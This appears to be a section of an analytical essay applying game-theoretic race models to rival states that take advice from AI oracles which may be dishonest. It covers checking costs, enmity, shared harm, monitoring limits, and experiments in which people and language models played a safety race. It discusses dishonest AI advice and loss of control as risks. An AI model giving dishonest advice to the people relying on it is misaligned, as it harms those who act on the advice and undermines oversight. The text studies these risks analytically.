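For *e* = 0.5, the boundaries are 1/4 and 1/3. The second boundary is always higher, so as *m* rises the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma, and then to a game where checking is always better.

A state is more willing to follow its oracle when its rival also follows, because it has less to lose. When the oracles are honest, following raises its payoff by 0.25 whether the rival follows or checks. Against a checker, the state would give up a certain victory worth 1 by following a dishonest oracle, so it should follow if *m* × 1 is less than 0.25. Against a follower, it would give up only an even contest worth 0.75, so it should follow if *m* × 0.75 is less than 0.25.

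Dividing by 1 − *m* factors out the danger from the rival's oracle, which a state faces whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in the race to build general AI, the shared catastrophe drops out of the decision completely, so its size does not deter anyone. That conclusion does not apply to this game, because each state can still avoid the danger from its own oracle.

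The range in which checking is always better exists only because the second follower adds to the danger. In the treasure game with a shared catastrophe, one follower created all the danger, so a state whose rival had already followed always did better by following too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also assumes that two countries speeding up AI development create no more risk than one, and acknowledges that its results could change otherwise. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also starts with a game where only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. Its author accepts in the comments that mutual restraint could become the only stable outcome at high risk if the loser's AI could cause one too.

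This result requires the two oracles to fail independently. If both states use copies of the same system, the copies are probably honest or dishonest together, and a second state following its oracle adds no danger. At *m* = 0.4, mutual following would then give each state a payoff of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, while a state that checks as its rival follows would get 0.30. The game would again be a trust dilemma, and it would be stable for both states to follow blindly even though the oracle is dishonest four times in ten.

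A state without a rival would win this game whether it checked or followed. It would get 1 by checking and 1 − *m* by following, so it would always check. All following is therefore overtrust, and it happens even though both states know *m* exactly.

A more honest oracle can also leave both states worse off. When *m* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, they move from mutual checking, with a payoff of 0.75 each, to mutual following, with a payoff of 0.6075 each. The game exaggerates this effect because advice in it is useful only for beating the rival. Suppose sound advice also gave each follower, but not checkers, a benefit worth 0.2, such as better health or more wealth. The payoff from mutual following at *m* = 0.1 would then be 0.81 × 0.95, or about 0.77. Both states would prefer this to mutual checking, so neither would need protection from the other.

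### The size of the tax

The model so far assumes that a checker always loses to a follower with an honest oracle, but in most contests a few months' delay is not decisive. Suppose the follower wins only 60 per cent of the time, so *w* = 0.6, and keep *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1. A state that follows while its rival checks gets 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.72, which is less than the 0.75 from mutual checking. A state that checks while its rival follows gets 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.63, which is more than the 0.6075 from mutual following. Each state therefore does better by checking whatever its rival does, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears even though the oracles and the enmity are the same as before.

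The discounting tax in this game is what a checker loses by facing a follower with an honest oracle instead of another checker, which is *e*(*w* − 1/2). At *w* = 1 it is 0.25, and at *w* = 0.6 it is 0.05. The boundaries for *e* = 0.5 move with it:

| Follower's chance of beating a checker | Follow a checker if *m* is below | Follow a follower if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 7% |
| 80% | 17% | 20% |
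| 100% | 25% | 33% |

At *m* = 0.1, a follower has to win about two contests in three against a checker before following is worth the risk. A government deciding whether to check should therefore ask how often the delay from checking would make it lose the contest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find the same tendency in a more general version of the race model, where states keep full precautions if a small lead barely affects who wins.

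The tax reduces the risk of disaster only if checking works. Suppose that reviewers catch half of all dishonest advice, with *m* = 0.3 and *w* = 1. Each checker now causes a disaster with probability 0.15. Mutual checking yields 0.85² × 0.75, or about 0.54, while following against a checker yields 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.60. Against a follower, checking yields about 0.30 and following about 0.37. Following is better in both cases, so the weaker checks have turned the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. If reviewers catch nothing, they only waste time, and following is better at any value of *m*.

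A state that cannot check its oracle's advice can still refuse to act on it. Refusing avoids the disaster as reliably as perfect checking would, but it handicaps the state permanently instead of only delaying it, so *w* is likely to be higher. When advice is beyond human review, the relevant comparison is between following the oracle and competing without it.

### Enmity

Enmity widens the range of *m* in which states follow. With *w* = 1, the boundaries are:

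| Enmity | Follow a checker if *m* is below | Follow a follower if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

At *e* = 1, a state gains nothing from caution if its rival follows its own oracle. If the rival's oracle is honest, the rival wins, which is as bad as a disaster, and if it is dishonest, there is a disaster anyway. The state should therefore follow its own oracle even if it is 99 per cent sure that the oracle is dishonest. At *e* = 0.1, the prisoner's dilemma remains only for oracles that are at least 95 per cent likely to be honest, and a trust dilemma arises in almost no cases.

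Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster, so it depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as on how much the two sides dislike each other. Suppose a government values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at −5. Compared with its own victory, the rival's victory is 0.5 worse and a disaster is 6 worse, so its enmity is 0.5/6, or about 0.08. It should then follow only if *m* is below about 4 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm from a disaster as a separate quantity that can exceed the value of winning. Increasing that harm in the two-state game has exactly the same effect as lowering enmity.

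Two leaders with the same oracle and the same evidence can therefore reach opposite decisions. A leader who believes the rival's victory would end the nation has an enmity near 1, while one who thinks a dishonest oracle could cause human extinction, and that life under the rival's dominance would be bad but bearable, has an enmity near 0. Because they disagree about what they stand to lose, better tests of the oracle would not settle the disagreement unless they changed *m* a lot.

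Enmity can also change by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that AI developers in the race model take more precautions if the winner must donate part of its prize to causes that the losers also value, because losing is then less bad. In the two-state game at *m* = 0.1 and *w* = 1, such an agreement would have to lower enmity from 0.5 to about 0.18 before checking became the better choice whatever the rival did. The loser would then have to receive more than 80 per cent of the value of winning, which would be hard for two hostile states to agree to.

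### Who bears the harm

Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster. Bova and colleagues point out that this implies the disaster affects all teams equally. This assumption fits the accidental release of a misaligned superintelligence and some bad advice from an oracle, such as a plan for a first strike that escalates into nuclear war. It doesn't fit a financial plan that bankrupts the treasury, which mainly hurts the state that carries it out and may benefit its rival.

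Suppose a dishonest oracle ruins only the state that follows it, and a rival that escapes ruin then wins safely. Let *e* = 0.5, *w* = 1 and *m* = 0.3, the values that produced a trust dilemma when the harm was shared. A state that follows its oracle while its rival checks still gets 0.70, compared with 0.75 if both check. A state that checks while its rival follows now gets 1 if the rival's oracle is dishonest and 0.5 if it is honest, for an average of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65.

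If both states follow, a state gets nothing when its own oracle is dishonest. When its oracle is honest, it gets 1 if the rival is ruined and 0.75 on average if not. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.7 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.75) = 0.5775. Checking against a follower yields 0.65, so checking is now better even when the rival follows, because a state that checks can profit from its rival's mistake.

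The trust dilemma disappears in this version. If the rival checks, following the oracle is worthwhile when *m* is below 25 per cent, as before, but if the rival follows, it is worthwhile only when *m* is below about 24 per cent. The prisoner's dilemma remains for more reliable oracles. At *m* = 0.1, a state whose rival follows gets 0.55 by checking and about 0.70 by following, so even when the harm falls only on the state that follows, it is not enough to make states check an oracle that is probably honest. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where the risk also falls only on the player who takes it, two players who always race can likewise end up worse off than two who never do.

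A real oracle might give either kind of bad advice, and a state would not know in advance which. At *m* = 0.3, checking becomes the better reply to a follower once about a fifth of ruinous plans would hurt only the state that carried them out. Many ordinary mistakes in trade, taxation and weapons purchases are of that kind, so a government that checks its oracle's advice on those subjects may gain when a rival does not. Checking protects it much less on subjects such as nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, because its own caution cannot keep it safe from a rival's dishonest oracle.

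## Later race models: when caution loses and when it holds

In some race models written since 2016, careful competitors lose or stop being careful, while in others self-interest is enough to restrain everyone. The results differ mostly because of different assumptions about how long the contest lasts, what a side can expect if it waits, how bad a disaster is compared with defeat, and how much each side can observe about the other. All these models concern building or deploying AI, so applying them to oracles again means treating checks on advice as the precautions.

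### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who imitate whoever is doing well, without reasoning about their rivals' plans. A race takes *W* steps. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. Each step brings a small benefit *b*, and finishing first brings a large prize *B*.

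In a short race, the prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Suppose that *s* = 1.5, *p* = 0.6, and winning alone at the safe speed is worth 1 per unit of time.

- Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each.
- An unsafe developer who meets a safe one wins 1.5 times as quickly and keeps the prize 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.6. The safe one gets nothing.
- Two unsafe developers share a prize that arrives 1.5 times as quickly, and each keeps its share 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.3.

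This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, unsafe developers average 0.45 and safe ones 0.25, so unsafe behaviour spreads, although everyone would be better off if it did not. Safety is better for the whole population when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5 these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent, and between them unsafe behaviour spreads even though it makes the population worse off.

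The upper part of that range is a trust dilemma. At *p* = 0.7, an unsafe developer gets only 0.45 against a safe one, so neither of two safe developers has a reason to switch. Unsafe behaviour still tends to take over, because a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets nothing. A trust dilemma therefore does not guarantee restraint, even though restraint would be stable once everyone had adopted it.

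In a long race, the benefits of each step matter more because the prize is so distant, and safe behaviour wins at *p* = 0.6. A conditional strategy that begins safely and then copies the opponent's previous move also does well in long races. Han and colleagues find that it resists unsafe behaviour better than unconditional safety does when outside detection is rare, though it depends on seeing what the opponent did.

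Two rivals who consult oracles for decades about budgets and trade are in something like the long race. A government that expects one plan to settle a rivalry for good is in the short race, whether or not it is right. Caution also does worse in the short race than in many real contests, because the safe developer gets nothing even if the unsafe one fails. If the safe developer won the prize when that happened, it would average 0.6 against an unsafe rival, twice what it would get by being unsafe too.

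### The rising cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* attributes the pressure to a difference between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. Some work is therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The paper calls this the "runaway risk zone". Using unverified output there is rational for each user because other people bear part of the risk.

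Suppose that checking a plan costs a firm 10, that 5 per cent of plans are unsound, and that an unsound plan costs the firm 100 and everyone else 400. Skipping the check saves the firm 10 and costs it 5 on average, so the firm skips it, and everyone else loses 20 on average. The firm has this incentive even without a competitor. A competitor adds to the pressure because it can also skip the check and charge less.

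The paper predicts that the problem will get worse. People learn to check work by doing junior jobs that machines are taking over, so the supply of capable reviewers shrinks. Asking a second AI to review the first one helps only if the two have different blind spots. If this is right, the discounting tax on a state that checks its oracle's advice will grow, since the advice becomes more valuable while the review takes as long as before. These predictions come from an economic theory and do not specify how fast the tax would grow.

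### Whether shared ruin deters

The claim in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody comes from comparing two payoffs. Two powers can each deploy a general AI, which costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*. A safe AI is worth *V* to the power that deploys it first, and an unsafe one costs both powers *D*. If the winner takes everything:

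- the power that deploys first gets *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*;
- the other power gets −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a power compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever *V* > *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But going first is better than leaving the technology alone only if *V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where powers deploy although they expect to lose by it.

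With *π* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20, the region runs from *V* = 1.25 to *V* = 6.25. At *V* = 5, a power expects −1 from going first and −4 from going second, so it goes first. If *D* rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 26.25. On this reasoning, a worse catastrophe widens the range of *V* in which the powers act against their own interests.

The argument depends on leaving out a third outcome, in which neither power deploys and both get 0. The paper excludes this outcome because it assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if this power does not. If the outcome is included, the suicide region becomes a trust dilemma, in which going first is better than going second but mutual restraint is better than either. The size of the catastrophe then matters again. At *V* = 5 and *D* = 20, a power should wait if it is more than 75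 per cent sure that its rival will wait too. At *D* = 100, it needs to be only 15 per cent sure. The prospect of shared ruin therefore strongly deters a power that has real doubt about whether its rival will deploy, but not one that is certain it will.

The cancellation also requires both systems to be equally dangerous. If a power thinks its own AI is safer, it has another reason to hurry, which the paper calls the saviour premium. The premium equals *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If *D* = 20 and a power thinks its own AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 per cent, the premium adds 4 to the value of going first. The power would then deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to keep the worse system from being used. Two rival governments could both reason this way about their oracles, although at least one would be wrong to think its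 own more trustworthy.

One remedy in the paper is to share the prize with the loser. The suicide region disappears if the loser's share is at least (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*). This minimum share is 44 per cent at *D* = 20 and approaches one half as *D* grows.

Katzke and Futerman start from similar premises and conclude that mutual restraint is much better than a race. People who want a state to race for superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Winning would also be dangerous, because a system that escaped control could defeat the state that built it, and whoever commanded a controllable system could overthrow their own government.

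In the illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a state should hold back when *q* is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 1/2.

When *q* is 0, a state in this game should race, just as in the suicide region. The two papers therefore differ less over the payoffs than over what a state can expect of its rival. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States goes ahead. It believes that its own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it accepts the 10 per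 cent risk to avoid the 20 per cent one.

Their case for restraint is weaker for oracles. A rival has less reason to bomb a ministry that takes advice than a data centre about to produce a decisive weapon, and it may not know that the ministry takes advice at all. Dishonest advice could still lead to a loss of control. But winning carries fewer dangers, so mutual checking is probably not ten times as good as mutual following, and each state would need more confidence in its rival than 1/9.

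### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate when a pause in developing superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. If two states make the same choice, the one in front wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. This is a contest function, a formula that turns relative strength into a chance of winning. When σ is small, even a slight lead makes the state in front almost certain to win.

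A state that races avoids disaster with probability *s* if it wins, and gains 1 − *s* in effective strength over a state that pauses. Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 0.85. With *σ* = 0.1, a state that races against an equal rival that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*. If *L* is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it should pause

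- alongside a rival that pauses, if *C* ≥ (*WL*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) − 1;
- against a rival that races, if *C* ≥ (*sWL*/(1 − *s*)) × (e^((1 − *s*)/*σ*) − 1) − 1.

The table gives the smallest *C* that satisfies each condition, calculated from these formulas with *s* = 0.85.

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
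| Equal states, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| State ahead by 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| State behind by 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they face a trust dilemma. More uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds, because a racing state is less sure that cutting corners will win the race.

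When one state has a lead, the two states have different incentives. At *C* = 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the state behind races because it would probably lose otherwise. When *C* is above 3.6, the state behind also prefers to pause if the leader does. A moratorium between unequal states therefore depends mainly on how much the state behind fears a disaster.

These thresholds need one change before they apply to oracles, because the model assumes that racers who take smaller risks also gain less speed. A state that skips a six-month review saves six months whether its oracle is honest 85 or 99 per cent of the time. If the speed gained stays the same and *s* rises to 0.99, the first threshold for equal states rises from 1.6 to about 38. A government would then hold back alongside a cautious rival only if it thought a disaster was about 38 times as bad as a victory was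 good, with defeat counted as zero. Some people think human extinction is that bad, but few would think so of most harm that bad advice can do. Self-interest therefore favours checking mainly when there is a fair chance that the oracle is dishonest or when the worst outcome is close to extinction.

Those two models treat the race as a single decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, and each firm can advance its technology at any speed from 0 to 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

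Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing together at speed *g*. If both firms pace, each gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth from its own work but gains (1 − *g*)*β* because its rival does it less damage. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α* and gains nothing from its rival. The outcome depends on how these costs compare with *λ*, the rate at which disasters strike during a race:

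- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is stable.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At *λ* = 0.9, with both firms level with safety research, mutual pacing gives each firm 0.40 per unit of current profit and mutual racing gives 0.345. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader who slows down while the rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. Joint restraint would raise each firm's payoff by 16 per cent, but the leader keeps racing because slowing down alone would lower its payoff by 1.5 per cent.

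The distance between the thresholds is (1 − *g*)*β*, which depends on how much the rivals hurt each other. If *β* were 0, each firm would slow down exactly when joint restraint was worthwhile, and neither would need any assurance. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. For oracles, this suggests that quicker methods of checking would shrink the advantage of a state that skips the check and reduce the assurance each side needs from the other.

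### Rivalry and impatience

An agreement between rivals can remove only the haste that comes from rivalry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much that is in a model of three AI laboratories. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a lab accepts another month of delay if the month reduces the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by more than a certain amount. Gan calls this amount the hurdle. For *N* competing labs it is

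*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and *π* here is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner.

With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 8.25 per cent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the market. A common rule that served all three labs would have a hurdle of 0.25 per cent a month. If the labs race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent.

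Gan also removes the causes of haste one at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that provides only 39 per cent of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest provides 65 per cent of the improvement. In a version where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, that average is 44 per cent.

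These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. That choice ruled out a result in which the labs race slowly. The more reliable result is that a discount rate of 3 per cent a year cannot by itself explain such haste. Rivalry is a plausible additional cause.

One careful lab reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as a rule for all three labs. If one lab slows to the speed set by the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent.

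### Seeing how far a rival trusts its oracle

In the middle range of most of these models, restraint lasts only if each side expects the other to be restrained. This is a particular problem with oracles, because outsiders can hardly tell how much a government trusts its own oracle.

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, so a firm that breaks an understanding to pace can build up a lead before the other responds. With the values used above, their formula implies that pacing survives a delay of up to 0.61 units of time when the constant *λ* is 0.9, but only up to 0.09 when *λ* is 0.6. If the delay never ends, pacing survives only when *λ* is at least 1, where a firm would slow down whatever its rival did. Permanent concealment therefore prevents pacing in every case where each firm would slow down only if assured that the other would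 too.

A state's trust in an oracle is close to permanently concealed, because a rival sees the state's decisions but may never learn whether anyone reviewed the advice behind them.

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but a state that shows them too much exposes its military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies whose permitted and forbidden uses look alike, and for those that a state uses throughout its economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence projects, which would need huge data centres that satellites can see and that a state could keep separate from its other computing.

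Advice is among the cases where caution is hard to verify, because a government that checks its AI's advice and one that follows it unchecked may use the same system, ask the same question and get the same answer. They differ only in what officials do next. To prove that it had checked a plan, a government would have to show its rival the plan and the reviewers' objections, which would reveal its strategy and that strategy's weak points.

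The race papers suggest several ways to monitor AI development. The last column of the table lists what each would miss if states used it to monitor reliance on advice, which it was not designed to do.

| Method | What outsiders could learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres (Katzke and Futerman) | Roughly how large a system a state could run | Whether anyone acts on its answers |
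| Monitoring of computer chips (*Strategic Preemption*) | How much computing a state does | A single answer that changes a war plan, which takes very little computing |
| Independent audits and safety certificates (*Strategic Preemption*) | Whether the oracle passed its tests and whether a review office exists | Whether leaders wait for the office, and whether it ever says no |
| Whistleblowers (Katzke and Futerman) | What actually happens inside a ministry | Decisions by a few loyal people, and whether a given report is a plant |
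| Immediate publication of research findings (Gan) | How capable the rival's system is | Questions asked in secret, and the weight leaders give the answers |

Audits are probably the most practical of these, but they can leave the incentive to hurry in place. Gan considers a requirement that every lab devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent. The labs respond by putting more into capability research as well, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent. A treaty that required governments to maintain review offices could fail in a similar way if governments cited the offices' existence to justify acting faster.

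Katzke and Futerman reply to such worries that verification need not be perfect, because each side in a trust dilemma needs only enough confidence to start, and trust can grow as the agreement holds. But the confidence needed depends heavily on how likely the oracles are to be dishonest. In the two-state game of the previous section, if each oracle is dishonest with probability 0.3, a state should check its own when it is at least 26 per cent sure that its rival checks too. If that probability is 0.26, the state must be at least 80 per cent sure. No government could estimate an oracle's honesty precisely enough to know which case it was in. Trust would also grow slowly, because even after a year, well-hidden cheating would look much like compliance from outside.

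Rivals who already own oracles also lack the calm early period that a race to build AI could have. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that reliable monitoring would calm such a race for as long as it showed that the rival was far from finishing. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a side that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. A government that already has an oracle can go from checking every answer to following one blindly within a day, without building anything that an inspector could have noticed.

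Rivals could instead agree to limit the actions that advice leads to. If a treaty required 60 days' notice before any large troop movement, neither state could gain more than a few days by skipping a 60-day review of a plan that involved such a movement. The discounting tax on these plans would nearly vanish, and neither state would need to know how the other made its decisions. The treaty would not help with actions that depend on secrecy, such as a cyber-attack, or with decisions too ordinary for any treaty to cover, such as where to invest in research. It also would not guarantee a review, since a government could let the 60 days pass without reading the plan.

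## Experiments on racing and on reliance on machine advice

The race models assume that competitors weigh the risk of disaster against the chance of winning and act on the result. Some experimenters have tested this by paying volunteers to race each other. Others have measured how closely people follow a machine's advice, usually when they have no competitor.

### A technology race played for money

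The nearest laboratory counterpart to the race models is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited people online and paired them, with each player acting for a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player 1 step forward, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

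Playing Unsafe created a private risk that only a winner faced. Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different pairs. If the maximum was 60 per cent and the winner had played Unsafe in half the rounds, the winner had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything earned in the race.

The table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length, calculated from these rules.

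| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

The sums of money were tiny, but the relative payoffs matched those of a bitter rivalry. In a nine-round race, a winner who avoided a setback earned at least 110 points, a loser earned between 5 and 17, and a winner who suffered a setback earned nothing. Losing was therefore almost as bad as suffering a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.9. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how a government would behave if it feared disaster much more than defeat.

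Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both cases. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not.

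They added the 10 per cent version later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, so risk made some difference, but much less than it would have made to a calculating player. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed Domingos and Han's model of the game, in which players copy whichever strategies earn most. At its main setting, the reconstructed model predicts Unsafe play 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. Real players did not switch from racing to caution at any such threshold, so the exact boundaries in the race models are better read as descriptions of incentives than as forecasts of when people will become careful.

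The bottom row of the table suggests one reason why the maximum risk mattered so little. A single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and in a nine-round race that move carried at most a 10 per cent risk. Players were tempted to be slightly less careful than their rivals, which was nearly as profitable when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 10 per cent. A state that skips only the last week of a review is in a similar position.

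### How players responded to their rivals

After neither prediction held, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest regression was 0.607, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after the opponent did. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to the other.

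The size of the effect is uncertain, though. In the type of regression that Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient was 0.28, just short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). A coefficient of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance of Unsafe play to 57 per cent. Part of the larger figure may reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the coefficients show associations and do not prove that one player's move caused the other's.

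The evidence on race position is weaker still, despite the paper's title. Among players who had just played Safe against a Safe rival, being a step further ahead lowered the chance of an Unsafe move from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent. This result was barely significant when the regression included the player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without it (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

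Every player in this experiment had a rival, so we can't tell from it how much risk they would have taken alone. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) varied competition by changing how much two firms earned when their technology was equally advanced. The less they earned while level, the more reason each had to get ahead. Aghion and colleagues found that stronger competition made level firms invest more in research but made firms that were behind invest less, especially when little time remained. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, another laboratory experiment, similarly found that players worked hardest when tied and least when behind.

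These results do not necessarily contradict the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, because they measure investment rather than risk-taking. Investment costs money whether or not it succeeds, so a player with little hope of winning saves by giving up. In Domingos and Han's game, a trailing player lost nothing by making an Unsafe move unless he went on to win or tie. Following an oracle without checking its advice is like the Unsafe move in that it takes less effort than checking, but ruinous advice can hurt a losing state as badly as a winning one. No laboratory result settles whether a trailing government would give more weight to the saved effort or to the risk of ruin.

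People may also react to what they think the rival is. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back against one labelled an optimising machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which the label alone produced this effect. If governments reacted the same way, a state might compete less fiercely once it believed an oracle was running its rival's strategy. It might equally see an oracle-guided rival as a more dangerous human one, since people would still be giving the orders.

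### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. They compared 60 player records from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

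People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. When Pham and colleagues used a computer to group similar sequences of moves, they found people in all eleven groups, while most models kept to a few patterns. For example, 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three groups, all of them mainly Safe. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is far closer to a calculated threshold than anything people did.

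The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, it predicted almost nothing, and the gap between the players was the best predictor. Two populations with the same average could therefore respond very differently to a rival who started to cut corners.

A single sentence in the prompt could outweigh all of this. Pham and colleagues told some models about their company executive's attitude to risk, using one of six descriptions ranging from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to play.

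The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. The researchers describe all their findings as exploratory.

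Nobody asked the models for advice in this study, but the results suggest a problem for anyone who does. If a government asked one of them whether to wait for a review, the answer might depend mostly on which company built the model or how an official worded the question. Two rivals using different systems could then get opposite advice about the same contest without knowing why.

### News of what rivals have adopted

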